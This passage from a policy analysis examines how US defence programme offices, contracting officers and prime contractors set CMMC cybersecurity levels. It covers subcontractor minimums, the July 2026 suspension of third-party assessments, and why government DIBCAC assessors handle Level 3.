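Before CMMC took effect, the department estimated what information its contractors would handle. The shares below come from its cost analysis, as Camejo reports them.

| Information | Share of contractors | Outcome under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| FCI only | 63% | Level 1 (Self) |
| CUI, but none in the Defense grouping | 2% | At least Level 2 (Self) |
| CUI in the Defense grouping | 35% | At least Level 2 (C3PAO) |

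Of every 1,000 contractors, about 630 would have no CUI, 20 would have only CUI from outside the Defense grouping, and 350 would have CUI from within it. Those 350, roughly 95 per cent of the contractors with any CUI, would have needed an outside assessment.

These figures suggest that the department expected offices to exercise little discretion. The memorandum's "high risk" test, which lets an office choose between a self-assessment and a C3PAO, would matter for only about 20 contractors in every 1,000. For the 350 in every 1,000 with defence-related CUI, the office had only to decide whether to require Level 3, which the department meant to reserve for its most critical work.

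The shares are percentages of contractors, but a programme office decides the level for each contract. A large company may have hundreds of defence contracts, some with CUI and some without. The forecast therefore gives only a rough idea of how often an office would face a borderline decision.

The memorandum also relies on officials to identify CUI correctly. If an official marks a harmless drawing as controlled technical information, the supplier moves from Level 1 to Level 2 (C3PAO) without anyone in the programme office separately judging the risk. Officials still have much of the discretion that the memorandum appears to remove, but they exercise it earlier, when they mark documents.

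### What the registry categories miss

There are good reasons to base the minimum on a registry category. Two officials looking at the same correctly marked drawing should arrive at the same level, even if neither knows much about cyber security. A company can also make a reasonable guess at the level before the solicitation appears, which helps when preparing for certification takes months. If every office had to weigh mission, threat and impact from scratch, planning would be much harder for suppliers.

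A document's category reflects which law or policy covers it, which is a poor measure of the damage its loss would do. Controlled technical information can describe a simple bracket or an advanced radar, and the memorandum requires at least a C3PAO assessment for both.

Some CUI outside the Defense grouping could be very damaging if disclosed. Crowell & Moring list Protected Critical Infrastructure Information among the kinds of CUI for which a self-assessment is the minimum. Companies give the government this information about the security of things like power grids and water systems. The Defense grouping has a separate category for infrastructure that the department depends on, so a file on a weakness in a civilian power station may require only a self-assessment, while a file on a similar weakness in a military base's generators requires an assessment by a C3PAO.

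The office can correct a level that is too low more easily than one that is too high. It can raise the level for the power station by finding a high risk, but it needs a waiver to lower the level for the bracket. A waiver requires a senior official's approval and is supposed to be rare.

This choice is defensible if leaks do far more harm than unnecessary assessments. But it depends on offices using their power to require a higher level, and they have several reasons not to.

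### What an office gains and loses

A programme office that chooses a high level gets better evidence that the contractor can protect its information. It can also defend its choice if something goes wrong, since nobody is likely to blame an official for requiring too much security. But fewer companies can bid, those that can may charge more, and the office may have to wait while a preferred supplier gets certified.

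If the office chooses a low level, it gets more bidders and can usually buy sooner. But it has to trust the contractor's own score, and Logzone's nearly perfect score shows how badly that can turn out. Theft may also go unnoticed for years. By the time it is discovered, the official who chose the level may have changed jobs, and the damage may fall on a different programme that uses the same part.

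An office with a tight schedule thus has a strong reason to stay at the minimum. It notices immediately when it loses a bidder, but it does not see the leak that a higher level prevents. Officials who mark documents have the opposite incentive, because an unnecessary mark has almost no consequences for them. The two biases could partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so for the right contracts. A contract involving a harmless drawing with an unnecessary mark would still require a C3PAO assessment, and an office in a hurry might leave a contract involving sensitive personnel records at self-assessment.

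The Department of War suggested in September 2025 that programme managers could require Level 2 (Self) at award and Level 2 (C3PAO) before the government exercised an option to extend the contract. This keeps more bidders in the competition and gives the winner time to prepare for the outside assessment. But the contractor would already have the CUI during the first contract period, so the information might leak before that assessment.

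### Evidence of inconsistency

The department did not strictly apply the memorandum's minimums when CMMC requirements began in November 2025. For the first year, it wanted offices to focus on self-assessments, and it expected some solicitations to require only Level 2 (Self) even when the CUI came from the Defense grouping. Offices could still require a C3PAO assessment, but only if market research gave them reason to believe there were enough qualified bidders and subcontractors for adequate competition.

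The Department of Defense expected outside assessments to be scarce at first. It forecast that C3PAOs would complete 135 certification assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. The gradual start gave the department time to train assessors and gave companies time to prepare.

It also meant that the level could depend on the market as well as the information. Suppose one office was buying fighter valves from an industry with a dozen certified suppliers, and another was buying equally sensitive pumps from an industry with only one. The first office could require a C3PAO assessment, while the second was supposed to accept self-assessments. But a foreign intelligence service would be no less interested in the pumps, and a small group of suppliers might even be easier to target.

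The two sets of CMMC rules also differed on whether an office had to include a requirement. JD Supra's *They're Here* points out that, under the programme regulation, all applicable solicitations were meant to include self-assessments from the start. Under the acquisition rule in the Federal Register, the contract clause would apply during the first three years if programme managers decided to impose a CMMC requirement. An official could reasonably have read the programme regulation as making a requirement mandatory and the acquisition rule as leaving it optional.

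Lawyers expected the most variation at Level 3. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMMC Level 3* (2024) criticised the proposed rule for leaving "particularly sensitive" CUI undefined, and doubted that offices would apply such a subjective standard evenly. The memorandum later helped somewhat by giving officials criteria to look for, namely advanced technology, aggregation and ubiquity, but Camejo considered the test much more subjective than the rest of the guide. The memorandum also referred to a further guidebook, which did not appear to be online when he wrote in August 2025.

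This is evidence that offices could reach different answers, but it doesn't measure how often they did. Offices had only eight months to apply the rules before the suspension, and the schedule did not include Level 3 requirements until the second phase, which never began. It is therefore too early to say whether the three criteria are workable.

The department's quarterly reports cover waivers, which are decisions to require less than the minimum. If offices also had to record each decision to require more than the minimum, and explain it in a sentence or two, the department could check whether similar programmes were getting different levels.

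## Writing the level into contracts and subcontracts

After the programme office chooses a CMMC level, the contracting officer puts it into the solicitation and the contract, but has very little say over what it should be. Neither usually chooses the level for subcontractors. The regulation sets minimum levels for them, and the prime contractor largely decides which minimum applies.

### The contracting officer's duties

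Contracting officers follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the department's rules to the government-wide purchasing rules. Under DFARS Subpart 204.75, the officer must put a CMMC level in the solicitation "if provided by the program office or the requiring activity", and otherwise has no level to insert.

From 10 November 2028, the CMMC clause must go into every contract for which the office determines that the contractor will have to use its own systems to handle FCI or CUI, unless the requirement is waived or the purchase is solely of commercially available off-the-shelf items. The date comes from the original schedule, which gave offices three years of discretion from November 2025. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, an article from a company that sells compliance software, wrongly describes it as a two-year delay caused by the suspension.

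The officer uses two standard texts. Provision 252.204-7025 states which level bidders need, and clause 252.204-7021 requires the winner to keep it for the life of the contract. According to the final rule in the Federal Register, the officer fills in one of the four CMMC outcomes in each text. The provision requires bidders to have "this CMMC level, or higher" before award, as quoted by PreVeil, another compliance vendor.

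The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) now directs contracting officers to a rewritten Part 240 of the DFARS for these instructions. A class deviation is an order for contracting officers across the department to depart from the published rules. Section 240.371 repeats subpart 204.75 almost word for word, and the provision and clause keep their old numbers.

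Before making an award, the officer looks up the bidder in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). The check applies to individual computer systems rather than to the company as a whole. Each CMMC assessment has a ten-character identifier, and the bidder provides the identifiers for the systems that will handle FCI or CUI under the contract. If the valve shop will keep drawings on its office network and on a separate network that runs its cutting machines, both networks need a current status at the right level. However, the officer checks only the identifiers the shop provides, so a shop that forgets its machine network could pass.

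The contracting officer must repeat the check before exercising an option or extending the contract, and whenever the contractor brings in a new system. A status lapses when the next assessment is due, or sooner if the company misses its annual affirmation. A company could therefore win a five-year contract and lose its option because a manager forgot the affirmation.

None of this requires the officer to judge the shop's security. A draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) would have had officers work with the programme office to verify a company's status. The final version leaves the check to the contracting officer, which makes sense because the check is essentially a database search.

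### When the level looks wrong

A contracting officer may suspect that an office has asked for too high a level, for example because the drawings in the package look like ones the department has already published. Subpart 204.75 does not let the officer substitute another level, but the officer can ask the office which information requires that level and whether it wants to revise its requirement. The officer should ask before the solicitation comes out, because a later change requires an amendment and may alter who can bid.

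If an office mistakenly chooses Level 1 and then sends the contractor CUI, the contractor must still protect it under NIST SP 800-171. That requirement comes from clause 252.204-7012, the older clause on safeguarding defence information, which officers must put in every contract except those solely for off-the-shelf items. But the department would have no CMMC result showing whether the contractor was meeting that requirement.

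A bidder should first ask the contracting officer which documents contain CUI and which registry category they fall into. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the bidder can file a bid protest with GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the requirement restricts competition more than the department's needs justify. GAO must receive the protest before the deadline for bids. The CMMC regulation gives companies no enforceable rights, so the protest would have to rest on general procurement law. The department would probably win if it had a plausible security reason for the requirement.

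When senior officials exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk and limit disclosure of their reasons, Part 240 expressly bars GAO and federal courts from reviewing the exclusion in a bid protest. Section 240.371 has no similar bar for CMMC levels.

A company that cannot reach the required level in time may still be able to work on the contract as a subcontractor, because subcontractors sometimes need a lower level than the prime contractor.

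### The subcontractor's minimum

Under section 170.23 of the programme regulation, in the eCFR, a subcontractor's minimum level depends on the information it will handle and the level in the prime contract.

| What the subcontractor handles | Level in the prime contract | Subcontractor's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Only FCI | Any level | Level 1 (Self) |
| CUI | Either self-assessed level, although a Level 1 contract should not involve CUI | Level 2 (Self) |
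| CUI | Either level with an outside assessment | Level 2 (C3PAO) |

A subcontractor that will handle neither kind of information on its own systems needs no CMMC status.

Level 3 does not automatically pass down to suppliers. This is reasonable when the prime needs Level 3 because it brings together drawings from hundreds of companies, since each supplier holds only its own drawings. It is less reasonable when the contract involves a breakthrough technology and one small supplier makes the most important component. In that case, officials could ask for more from the supplier, because Section 170.23, as republished by the website CustomsMobile, allows the department to "provide specific guidance pertaining to flow-down".

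The rule can also require a stricter assessment than the information seems to justify. Suppose a prime needs Level 2 (C3PAO) because it holds restricted drawings, and it hires a travel company that receives only the personal records of the air force's test pilots. Those records are CUI from outside the Defense grouping, so a contract involving only those records might have required just a self-assessment. Under section 170.23, the travel company needs a C3PAO assessment because the prime does.

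### A fuel valve and a heat-treatment shop

For example, the company that combines the design data for a new fighter hires a machine shop to make the fuel valve, and the shop sends the finished valves to another company for heat treatment. The table gives each company's minimum level under a Level 3 contract and under a contract at the highest level that offices can currently require.

| Company | What it receives | Prime contract at Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Prime contract at Level 2 (Self) |
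|---|---|---|---|
| Prime contractor | Design data for the whole aircraft | Level 3 (DIBCAC) | Level 2 (Self) |
| Machine shop | CUI drawings of the valve | Level 2 (C3PAO) | Level 2 (Self) |
| Heat-treatment shop, if it gets the drawings | The same CUI drawings | Level 2 (C3PAO) | Level 2 (Self) |
| Heat-treatment shop, if it gets only instructions without CUI | FCI | Level 1 (Self) | Level 1 (Self) |

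The last two rows describe the same heat-treatment shop doing the same job. If the machine shop attaches the full drawing to its order, the heat-treatment shop must meet 110 security requirements and, under a Level 3 prime contract, hire an outside assessor. If the machine shop can instead send a sheet with a temperature and a time, and nothing on it is CUI, the heat-treatment shop must meet 15 requirements and can assess itself.

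Often the machine shop can't keep CUI out of the sheet it sends to a heat treater, because the details the heat treater needs are hard to separate from the rest of the drawing. The sheet might have to give the alloy, the final hardness and the surfaces that need protection in the furnace. If those details come from a restricted drawing, the sheet may be CUI too.

The prime decides what information to send the machine shop, and the machine shop decides what to send the heat-treatment shop, usually under terms the prime wrote. No government official has to approve these choices. The regulation sets the minimum tier for each kind of information, but the prime chooses which kind its supplier gets, so in practice the prime assigns the supplier's tier.

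According to the law firm MSLaw, clause 252.204-7021 also requires a prime contractor to ensure that its subcontractors comply before it awards them work. Subcontractors have to post their self-assessment results and annual affirmations in SPRS, but a prime cannot look up another company's record there, so it has to ask the subcontractor for proof.

### Why a prime may ask for more

Section 170.23 sets only a minimum. A subcontract is an agreement between two private companies, so a prime can require a C3PAO assessment even if the regulation requires only a self-assessment, just as it can require a particular quality certificate.

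A prime may do so because a certificate from an outside assessor is better proof than a supplier's own score, particularly when the prime cannot see the supplier's record. A prime with 500 suppliers may also find it cheaper to impose one level on all of them than to work out what information each will receive. It may also want suppliers who can move to a more sensitive contract next year without months of preparation.

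The prime gets these benefits, while the supplier pays most of the cost, at least until the supplier can raise its prices. The prime therefore has little reason to look for the lowest sufficient level, so some primes demand Level 2 from machine shops that make ordinary commercial products. A supplier that disagrees can try to negotiate or turn down the work.

A prime contractor could reduce the number of suppliers that need a high level by removing CUI from the files it sends or by letting suppliers view drawings inside its own certified system. The prime gets no reward for this under the minimum requirement, because the savings go mainly to the suppliers.

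### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, two senior offices in the department took away most of the choice that programme offices still had. The chief information officer issued a memorandum suspending the second phase of CMMC, which would have begun on 10 November and made C3PAO assessments a general condition of award for contractors with CUI. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signed another memorandum telling officials how to carry out the suspension.

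The Department of War's procedures for the suspension limit offices to Level 1 (Self) and Level 2 (Self). Offices "may not designate" Level 2 (C3PAO) or Level 3 (DIBCAC), and nobody may grant waivers during the review. Some lawyers read the suspension more loosely than the wording of the procedures allows. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) told contractors that the department could still require a C3PAO assessment at its discretion.

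Offices that had already asked for a higher level had to withdraw the requirement. For open solicitations, the office sends the contracting officer an amended requirement, and the officer amends the solicitation as soon as practicable. For existing contracts, the officer removes the requirement before the next option period or in the next scheduled administrative modification. Fuentes and colleagues point out that the old terms bind the contractor until then, so the suspension alone does not allow a company to cancel its assessment.

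The July revision of the class deviation already required contracting officers to "collaborate with requiring activities to remove or revise" CMMC requirements. A revision of 3 September replaced it and kept that instruction. Trade publications reported that the suspension became binding on contracting officers with the September version, which Washington Technology described as a move from policy to an enforceable rule.

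The memoranda and deviations left the programme regulation in place, including its four outcomes and the five factors for choosing among them. But only two outcomes are now available, so the factors have almost no effect. A contract with CUI gets Level 2 (Self) and a contract with only FCI gets Level 1 (Self), so whoever decides whether the information is CUI in effect decides the level. Even if an office concluded that a contract involved a breakthrough technology and a determined adversary, it would still have to accept a self-assessment.

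### The reasons for the suspension

The chief information officer wrote in a memorandum that CMMC placed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small businesses and companies new to defence work. According to the National Law Review, the under secretary's memorandum linked the suspension to a wider plan to make purchasing faster and more flexible. The department gave its task force 60 days to review the whole programme and consider alternatives to third-party assessment.

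The department cited the Small Business Administration for the cost. MeriTalk reports the estimates as $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. These figures support the complaint about cost better than they support the suspension as a remedy. If the two estimates are comparable, a small business that assesses itself still pays about 65 per cent as much as one that hires an assessor, because most of the money goes on meeting the requirements, which the suspension left in place.

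Other estimates are much lower. Fuentes and colleagues cite the department's figure of about $105,000 for an outside assessment and put a small company's first-year cost of meeting NIST SP 800-171 at $148,200. The total, about $253,000, is less than half of the Small Business Administration's higher figure. Even on these estimates, the assessment accounts for only about 41% of the total.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave another reason at a conference in September, saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment shows only where a company stands on one day. She also said that more than half of the respondents to the department's request for comments favoured putting CMMC on hold and seeking some reform. Her criticism of assessments is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to a contractor's self-assessment, which also describes one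 day and which nobody outside the company checks.

### The assessors' reply

The Cyber AB, which accredits the C3PAOs, answered the department in August with *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026). The paper argues that the department has three ways to find out whether contractors protect CUI: trust their own assessments, send government inspectors or use accredited third parties. It calls self-assessment "a failed methodology" and considers government inspection infeasible on the necessary scale.

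The organisation also described assessing its own systems before government assessors examined them. It said the self-assessment lacked rigour despite its staff's best efforts, and traced this to a conflict of interest that most companies will recognise. The IT staff who fill in the assessment are often responsible for the security, so every gap they report may look to their managers like poor work. This is a better argument against self-assessment than a suspicion that contractors lie, because it applies to honest companies too.

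The Cyber AB is less convincing on cost. It points out that about 80 per cent of C3PAOs are small businesses and must meet the same 110 requirements as contractors with CUI. But C3PAOs specialise in cyber security. A machine shop with 12 employees may have nobody who can write a system security plan, and would have to hire someone. The Cyber AB also says in its response that some would-be C3PAOs failed, and that much of the required documentation adds work without reducing risk proportionately.

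The Cyber AB and its members have a stake in the result. More than 110 C3PAOs and 1,100 certified assessors prepared for a market the department had told them to expect. About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certifications since early 2025, and the Cyber AB asked the department to ensure that any new version of CMMC would recognise those certifications. These contractors paid for an assessment that their competitors no longer need, so if the new programme ignored their certificates, companies would learn to delay certification next time.

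### What an office can still require

The suspension did not change the duty to protect information. FAR clause 52.204-21 still applies to FCI, and DFARS clause 252.204-7012 still requires contractors to protect defence CUI and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Contractors must also keep posting scores and affirmations.

The department can still send its own assessors to a contractor under a separate clause. According to Kiteworks, if they find a lower score than the contractor reported, the contractor has 14 business days to produce more evidence or rebut the findings before the department posts the result.

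Programme offices may also "require additional cybersecurity protections as commensurate with law and regulation". An office worried about the fighter's design data could, for example, require the prime to keep it on a separate network, if it has a legal basis. However, the office could not use a CMMC certificate to check whether the prime had done so.

The main deterrent to a false self-assessment is therefore the False Claims Act. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the related aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies lacked required security plans, submitted inaccurate assessments and stored defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the right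 standard. The government did not identify any attack or data breach.

The settlement shows that companies can still pay heavily for breaking the underlying rules while the outside assessments are on hold. It also shows how slowly this kind of enforcement works. The alleged failures lasted from January 2018 to October 2024, long enough for a foreign intelligence service to copy many drawings.

### What prime contractors have done since

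The memoranda restrict government officials but not private companies. A prime contractor can still refuse to hire a machine shop that has no C3PAO certificate, even though the department can no longer require the contractor to have one.

Many primes seem to be keeping that option. Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, surveyed defence contractors in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk reports that 23.3 per cent of the primes were relaxing the suspended requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5 per cent were still deciding. Among subcontractors, 10.6 per cent said their primes had paused CMMC requirements, and 76.6 per cent had heard nothing from their primes about the suspension.

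Redspin has a commercial interest in these results because it earns money when contractors keep seeking certification. Its lead assessor used them to argue that a prime's deadline may matter more to a supplier than the government's. The sample may also be small. MeriTalk does not report the number of respondents, but 23.3 and 39.5 per cent match 10 and 17 primes out of 43. The survey is reasonable evidence that primes did not abandon outside assessments as soon as the government did, but poor evidence of how many will still want them in a year, especially as so many were undecided.

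The silence that subcontractors reported matters because a supplier's obligations depend on its subcontract. A heat-treatment shop that agreed in March to obtain a C3PAO certificate cannot assume that the July memoranda released it from that promise. Fuentes and colleagues advise primes to review whether such requirements are still enforceable, necessary or appropriate, and to tell their suppliers what they decide.

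The task force's 60 days ended on 11 September, but the pause was still in place in mid-November. Meanwhile, a machine shop with two prime customers may have one that accepts its self-assessment and another that demands a C3PAO certificate for drawings that are no more sensitive.

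## Why government assessors perform the Level 3 assessments

Private C3PAOs certify companies at Level 2, but the Department of Defense gave the Level 3 assessments, which are now suspended, to its own team at DIBCAC. The clearest reason the department has given is that using its own staff costs contractors less. There are better reasons, but the department has not clearly tied its choice to them.

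### The assessment centre and its older work

DIBCAC is part of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which oversees contractors' work on the department's behalf. Inside Defense's *Pentagon already scoring some contractors on cybersecurity via new assessment center* reports that DCMA set up the centre after senior acquisition officials pressed it to oversee contractors' cyber security more closely. In *DCMA Contributes to Cybersecurity Through DIBCAC*, Darren King, then the centre's director, says it began assessing large companies in July 2019.

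The centre started by checking compliance with NIST SP 800-171. The department recognises three grades of assessment against that standard, which differ in who conducts them and how thorough they are.

| Assessment | Who carries it out | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Scores itself against the 110 requirements |
| Medium | Government assessors | Review the contractor's score and security documents, and question its staff |
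| High | Government assessors | Do the same, and also inspect the systems and have staff demonstrate that the protections work |

All three have a top score of 110. CMMC did not replace these assessments, but a contractor that earned a perfect score on a High assessment before the CMMC regulation took effect receives Level 2 (C3PAO) status if the assessment covered the same systems.

DIBCAC is also the only body that may assess contractors at Level 3 or the C3PAOs' own systems, according to DCMA's *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*.

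### How a Level 3 assessment runs

Under 32 CFR 170.18, a company that combines the design data for a new fighter, for example, must first obtain a final Level 2 (C3PAO) status for every system that the Level 3 assessment will cover. A conditional status is not enough, so a private assessor must have confirmed that the company meets all 110 basic requirements before the government starts work.

The company then emails DIBCAC to request an assessment and attaches its Level 2 certificate. DIBCAC typically schedules assessments three to six months ahead, but the department can speed one up if its priorities change.

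The government assessors concentrate on the 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, but they may also make limited checks on the other 110. They look at some equipment more closely than the C3PAO had to, such as a test bench for aircraft parts with an old computer that cannot run modern security software. At Level 2, the company generally has to document such equipment but does not need it assessed against the other requirements. At Level 3, DIBCAC assesses it fully, though the company can meet a requirement by putting a protective device between the bench and the rest of the network.

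Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point. A company that meets them all receives a final Level 3 status. A company with at least 80 per cent of the points, or 20 requirements, can receive a conditional status if the gaps do not include certain critical requirements. It then has 180 days to close the gaps, and DIBCAC must confirm the fixes.

To keep a final status, the company needs new C3PAO and DIBCAC assessments every three years and a separate affirmation for each level every year.

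### Two requirements that call for judgement

One of the 24 requirements is a security operations centre, a team that watches the company's systems for signs of attack around the clock. Some of its staff may be remote or on call. An assessor working from a checklist could ask whether the company has such a team and mark the requirement as met.

Suppose an engineer's account starts copying hundreds of drawings of a fighter jet at three o'clock on a Sunday morning, and the alert goes to an analyst who is asleep at home. The assessor has to judge whether the analyst would notice it in time, and whether she could cut off a senior engineer's access without first waking her manager. Two companies could buy the same monitoring service and deserve different findings. A good assessor might pick a real alert from a recent weekend and ask the staff to show how they responded.

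Another requirement is that companies use threat intelligence (information about who is attacking and how) to guide their risk assessments and the design of their defences. A company can easily subscribe to reports and file them, so the assessor has to find out whether the reports changed anything. If a report warned that a foreign group was breaking in through the accounts that suppliers use to maintain test equipment, the company might have closed those accounts or watched them more closely. It might also have rightly done nothing because it has no such accounts.

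These judgements need experienced assessors, but not necessarily government ones. NIST's procedures for assessing the enhanced requirements allow self-assessments, independent third-party assessments and government-sponsored ones, as the Department of Defense acknowledged in its 2024 rule. Level 2 also involves some judgement, for example about whether a company reviews its risks often enough.

DIBCAC's assessors also need practice. *DIBCAC training strengthens defense industrial base* (Szoke, 2026) describes a week of training in Denver that covered threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that the usual alarms have missed. Trainers used interactive scenarios to teach assessors to evaluate the Level 3 requirements, which one DCMA specialist called a "complex and arduous learning topic".

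### The reason the department gave

The department originally planned to have private firms do the assessments. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) described a version of CMMC with five levels and gave the assessments to these firms, called C3PAOs. The top level added 61 practices and 5 processes to the 110 requirements, so private firms would have assessed companies against more additional measures than Level 3 now contains.

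The December 2023 proposed rule for the simpler programme that followed would have DIBCAC assess companies seeking Level 3. MeriTalk quoted the department as saying that government assessors would help reduce the programme's overall cost by "minimizing cost to industry for Level 3 assessments".

The department described the procedure in much more detail than the reasons for it. When it summarized the Level 3 provisions in the 2023 proposal and the 2024 rule, it directed companies to DIBCAC without explaining why a C3PAO could not do the assessments.

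Cost explains only part of the choice of government assessors. The contractor avoids a second assessor's fee, but taxpayers cover DIBCAC's costs instead, and the contractor still pays for the C3PAO assessment and the 24 extra protections. Saving contractors money would equally justify free government assessments at Level 2, where many small companies can barely afford a private one.

The department could not perform the Level 2 assessments itself without a far larger staff. DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities by October 2024, or about 68 a year since July 2019. At that pace, it would take more than 120 years to assess the 8,350 entities that the department expected to need Level 2 certification. DIBCAC had other work during those years and could hire more people, but no plausible amount of hiring would close the gap quickly. Level 3 covers few enough companies for the government to assess them.

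### Other possible reasons

The table sets the cost argument beside five others that could justify government assessment.

| Reason | Has the department stated it? | Does it favour government assessors? |
|---|---|---|
| It costs contractors less | Yes, with the 2023 proposal | Yes, but taxpayers pay instead |
| The programmes are especially sensitive | DIBCAC's director has stressed this, but not as a reason to exclude private firms | Only slightly, because a C3PAO assesses the same systems first |
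| One team can be more consistent | As an aim of DIBCAC's training, and also as an advantage of C3PAOs | Somewhat |
| The government knows more about threats | Not as a reason for this choice | Yes, if it cannot share the information with private assessors |
| The assessed company does not pay the assessor | Not as a reason for this choice | Yes |
| The government suffers the loss if secrets leak | Not as a reason for this choice | Yes, but it also suffers if a programme is late |

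The sensitivity of the programmes is the most obvious of these reasons but one of the weakest. DIBCAC's director, Nicholas DelRosso, told Szoke that the assessments "act as a gate for contractors supporting the department's most critical systems". That is a good argument for a strict assessment, but not for keeping private assessors away from the network, since the rules require a C3PAO to examine it before DIBCAC does. Certified private assessors must also pass a government background investigation.

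Consistency is a better argument for government assessors, though not a decisive one. One centre with few cases can compare its decisions more easily than dozens of competing firms can. But the department wrote in 2024 that independent C3PAOs would make the application of the Level 2 requirements more consistent, so it evidently did not think that only government staff could achieve consistency.

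Threat information helps a government assessor ask better questions. An assessor who knows that a foreign service has been targeting aircraft test data can closely examine how the company protects it. But the assessor could not reasonably fail the company for not acting on a warning it never received. The government would improve security more by warning the company before the assessment.

The best reason for using government assessors is that the company neither chooses nor pays them. At Level 2, companies "can shop for C3PAOs", as the Department of Defense put it, and a C3PAO that fails many clients may lose business to one known to be more lenient. Accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules limit this pressure, but the client still chooses its assessor. At Level 3, the company must use DIBCAC, which loses no fee by failing it.

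The government also has more to lose from a bad assessment than a private assessor does. A careless private assessor risks its accreditation and reputation, but if someone steals the fighter's design, the armed forces may have to fly an aircraft that an enemy understands. The government therefore has a strong reason to want an accurate assessment, though its individual assessors may not always feel the same pressure.

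### What government checks have found

The case for any outside assessment depends on how much contractors' own scores differ from an outside assessor's. Public evidence suggests that some of the contractors' scores are badly wrong but does not show how many.

The broadest finding is still from 2019, when the Inspector General found that contractors applied the CUI requirements inconsistently. In its March 2026 audit of CMMC, GAO examined the department's planning but did not do its own comparison of contractors' scores with government results.

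DIBCAC has better data, since it has examined companies that were already supposed to have scored themselves. A commenter on the 2023 proposal asked the Department of Defense to publish DIBCAC's results, arguing that they would justify CMMC better than the 2019 audit did. The department replied that this was beyond the scope of the rule. This was a missed opportunity, because even a table without company names, listing each contractor's own score beside DIBCAC's, would have shown Congress and suppliers how much outside assessment was likely to find.

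*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, a presentation by two of the centre's staff (Henderson and Spence, 2022), lists the ten requirements that companies most often fail. Encryption that meets the federal FIPS standard ranks first and multifactor authentication second. The list also includes scanning for weaknesses, reviewing security logs and testing the plan for responding to an attack.

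The list suggests how an honest company could score itself too highly. The company may encrypt every drawing and reasonably believe it has met the requirement, without realising that the encryption product must have passed a specific federal validation. It may also have written a good plan for responding to attacks but never tested it. An experienced assessor would ask for the validation certificate and the record of the last test.

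The clearest comparison covers only one company, Logzone. It shows how far a contractor's score can be from an auditor's, but Logzone ended up in a fraud settlement, so it is not a typical contractor.

DIBCAC's results would not give a reliable average either, even if the department published them all. They cover the major prime contractors, which can afford large security teams and so may do better than the average contractor. DIBCAC also considers threats and past incidents when it picks companies, and the companies it picks for those reasons may do worse.

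MITRE (2024), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, cited intrusions since 2017 when it told the department that in-person, independent audits were "a fundamental necessity". Its argument supports having someone other than the contractor carry out the check, but either a C3PAO or DIBCAC could do that.

### Assessing the private assessors

Before a C3PAO can certify anyone, DIBCAC must assess the systems where the C3PAO will keep client information. DIBCAC also assesses The Cyber AB. These checks make sense because a C3PAO's files may describe the security weaknesses of dozens of defence companies, which would be very useful to an attacker.

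The would-be C3PAOs that failed this check planned to assess other companies' security professionally, so their failures suggest that an ordinary machine shop might misjudge its own. The Cyber AB complains that C3PAOs that pass cannot use the result to qualify for defence contracts, even though they met the same requirements as the companies that can.

The government's limited capacity can also delay private assessors' entry into the market. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised C3PAOs, and another 14 organisations were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them, according to GAO. A further 14 had passed but still needed The Cyber AB's authorisation.

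A C3PAO can protect its own files well and still be poor at assessing another organisation's security. The Cyber AB is responsible for authorising only firms that meet all the requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that the department's Chief Information Officer had no quality assurance process for verifying that the Cyber AB did so. It warned that without one, the department could not be sure that all C3PAOs were qualified. It made ten recommendations to the Chief Information Officer, the CMMC office and DIBCAC's director.

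This weakness also affects Level 3. DIBCAC relies on a C3PAO to have checked the 110 basic requirements properly, and it may make only limited checks of its own. If the C3PAO missed an unprotected server, the government assessors could spend their time examining the company's advanced threat hunting and never find the server.

### Scarce assessors who work for the customer

Government assessment could delay important contracts. A company may need months to prepare for Level 2, then wait for a C3PAO, and then wait again for DIBCAC. DIBCAC also needs the same staff for its other duties, and any part of the department can request an assessment that takes priority in the schedule.

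The department reduced the burden by leaving most of the 110 basic requirements to the C3PAOs. The number of companies is also small. McDermott Will & Emery expected Level 3 to apply to a narrow group of contractors, which had probably dealt with government-led assessments before. These replies are reasonable as long as programme offices use Level 3 sparingly. If they used it for every advanced technology, DIBCAC would need many more assessors or would spend less time on each company.

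A more serious objection is that DIBCAC is part of the department that is buying the fighter and wants it on time. If only one company can combine the design data, failing that company could delay the whole programme. The assessors would know this and might be lenient to keep the fighter on schedule, much as a private assessor might be lenient to keep its fee.

DIBCAC's position gives it some protection from pressure by programme offices. Its assessors work for DCMA, not for the programme office that chose the level, and DCMA has described the centre as the department's independent assessor of the defence industry. Senior acquisition officials also pushed for the stronger oversight that led to DIBCAC's creation, so the people who buy weapons do not always want weaker checks. When waivers are available, an office that cannot wait can ask a senior official to waive the assessment openly, which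 is better than pressing an assessor to pass a company that should fail.

Appeals are less independent at Level 3, where contractors hold the most sensitive information, than at Level 2. Under section 170.7, as republished by CustomsMobile, a company that disagrees with DIBCAC has 21 days to appeal in writing, and a quality assurance team inside DIBCAC considers the case. At Level 2, a company can take a dispute with its C3PAO to The Cyber AB, a separate organisation.

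An appeal would not catch favouritism, because a company that passes too easily has no reason to complain. To catch it, someone outside both the programme and DIBCAC would have to re-examine a few of the passes. The Inspector General could do this and publish how often it disagreed with the original result, without naming the companies or describing their weaknesses.

### Government-led assessments during the suspension

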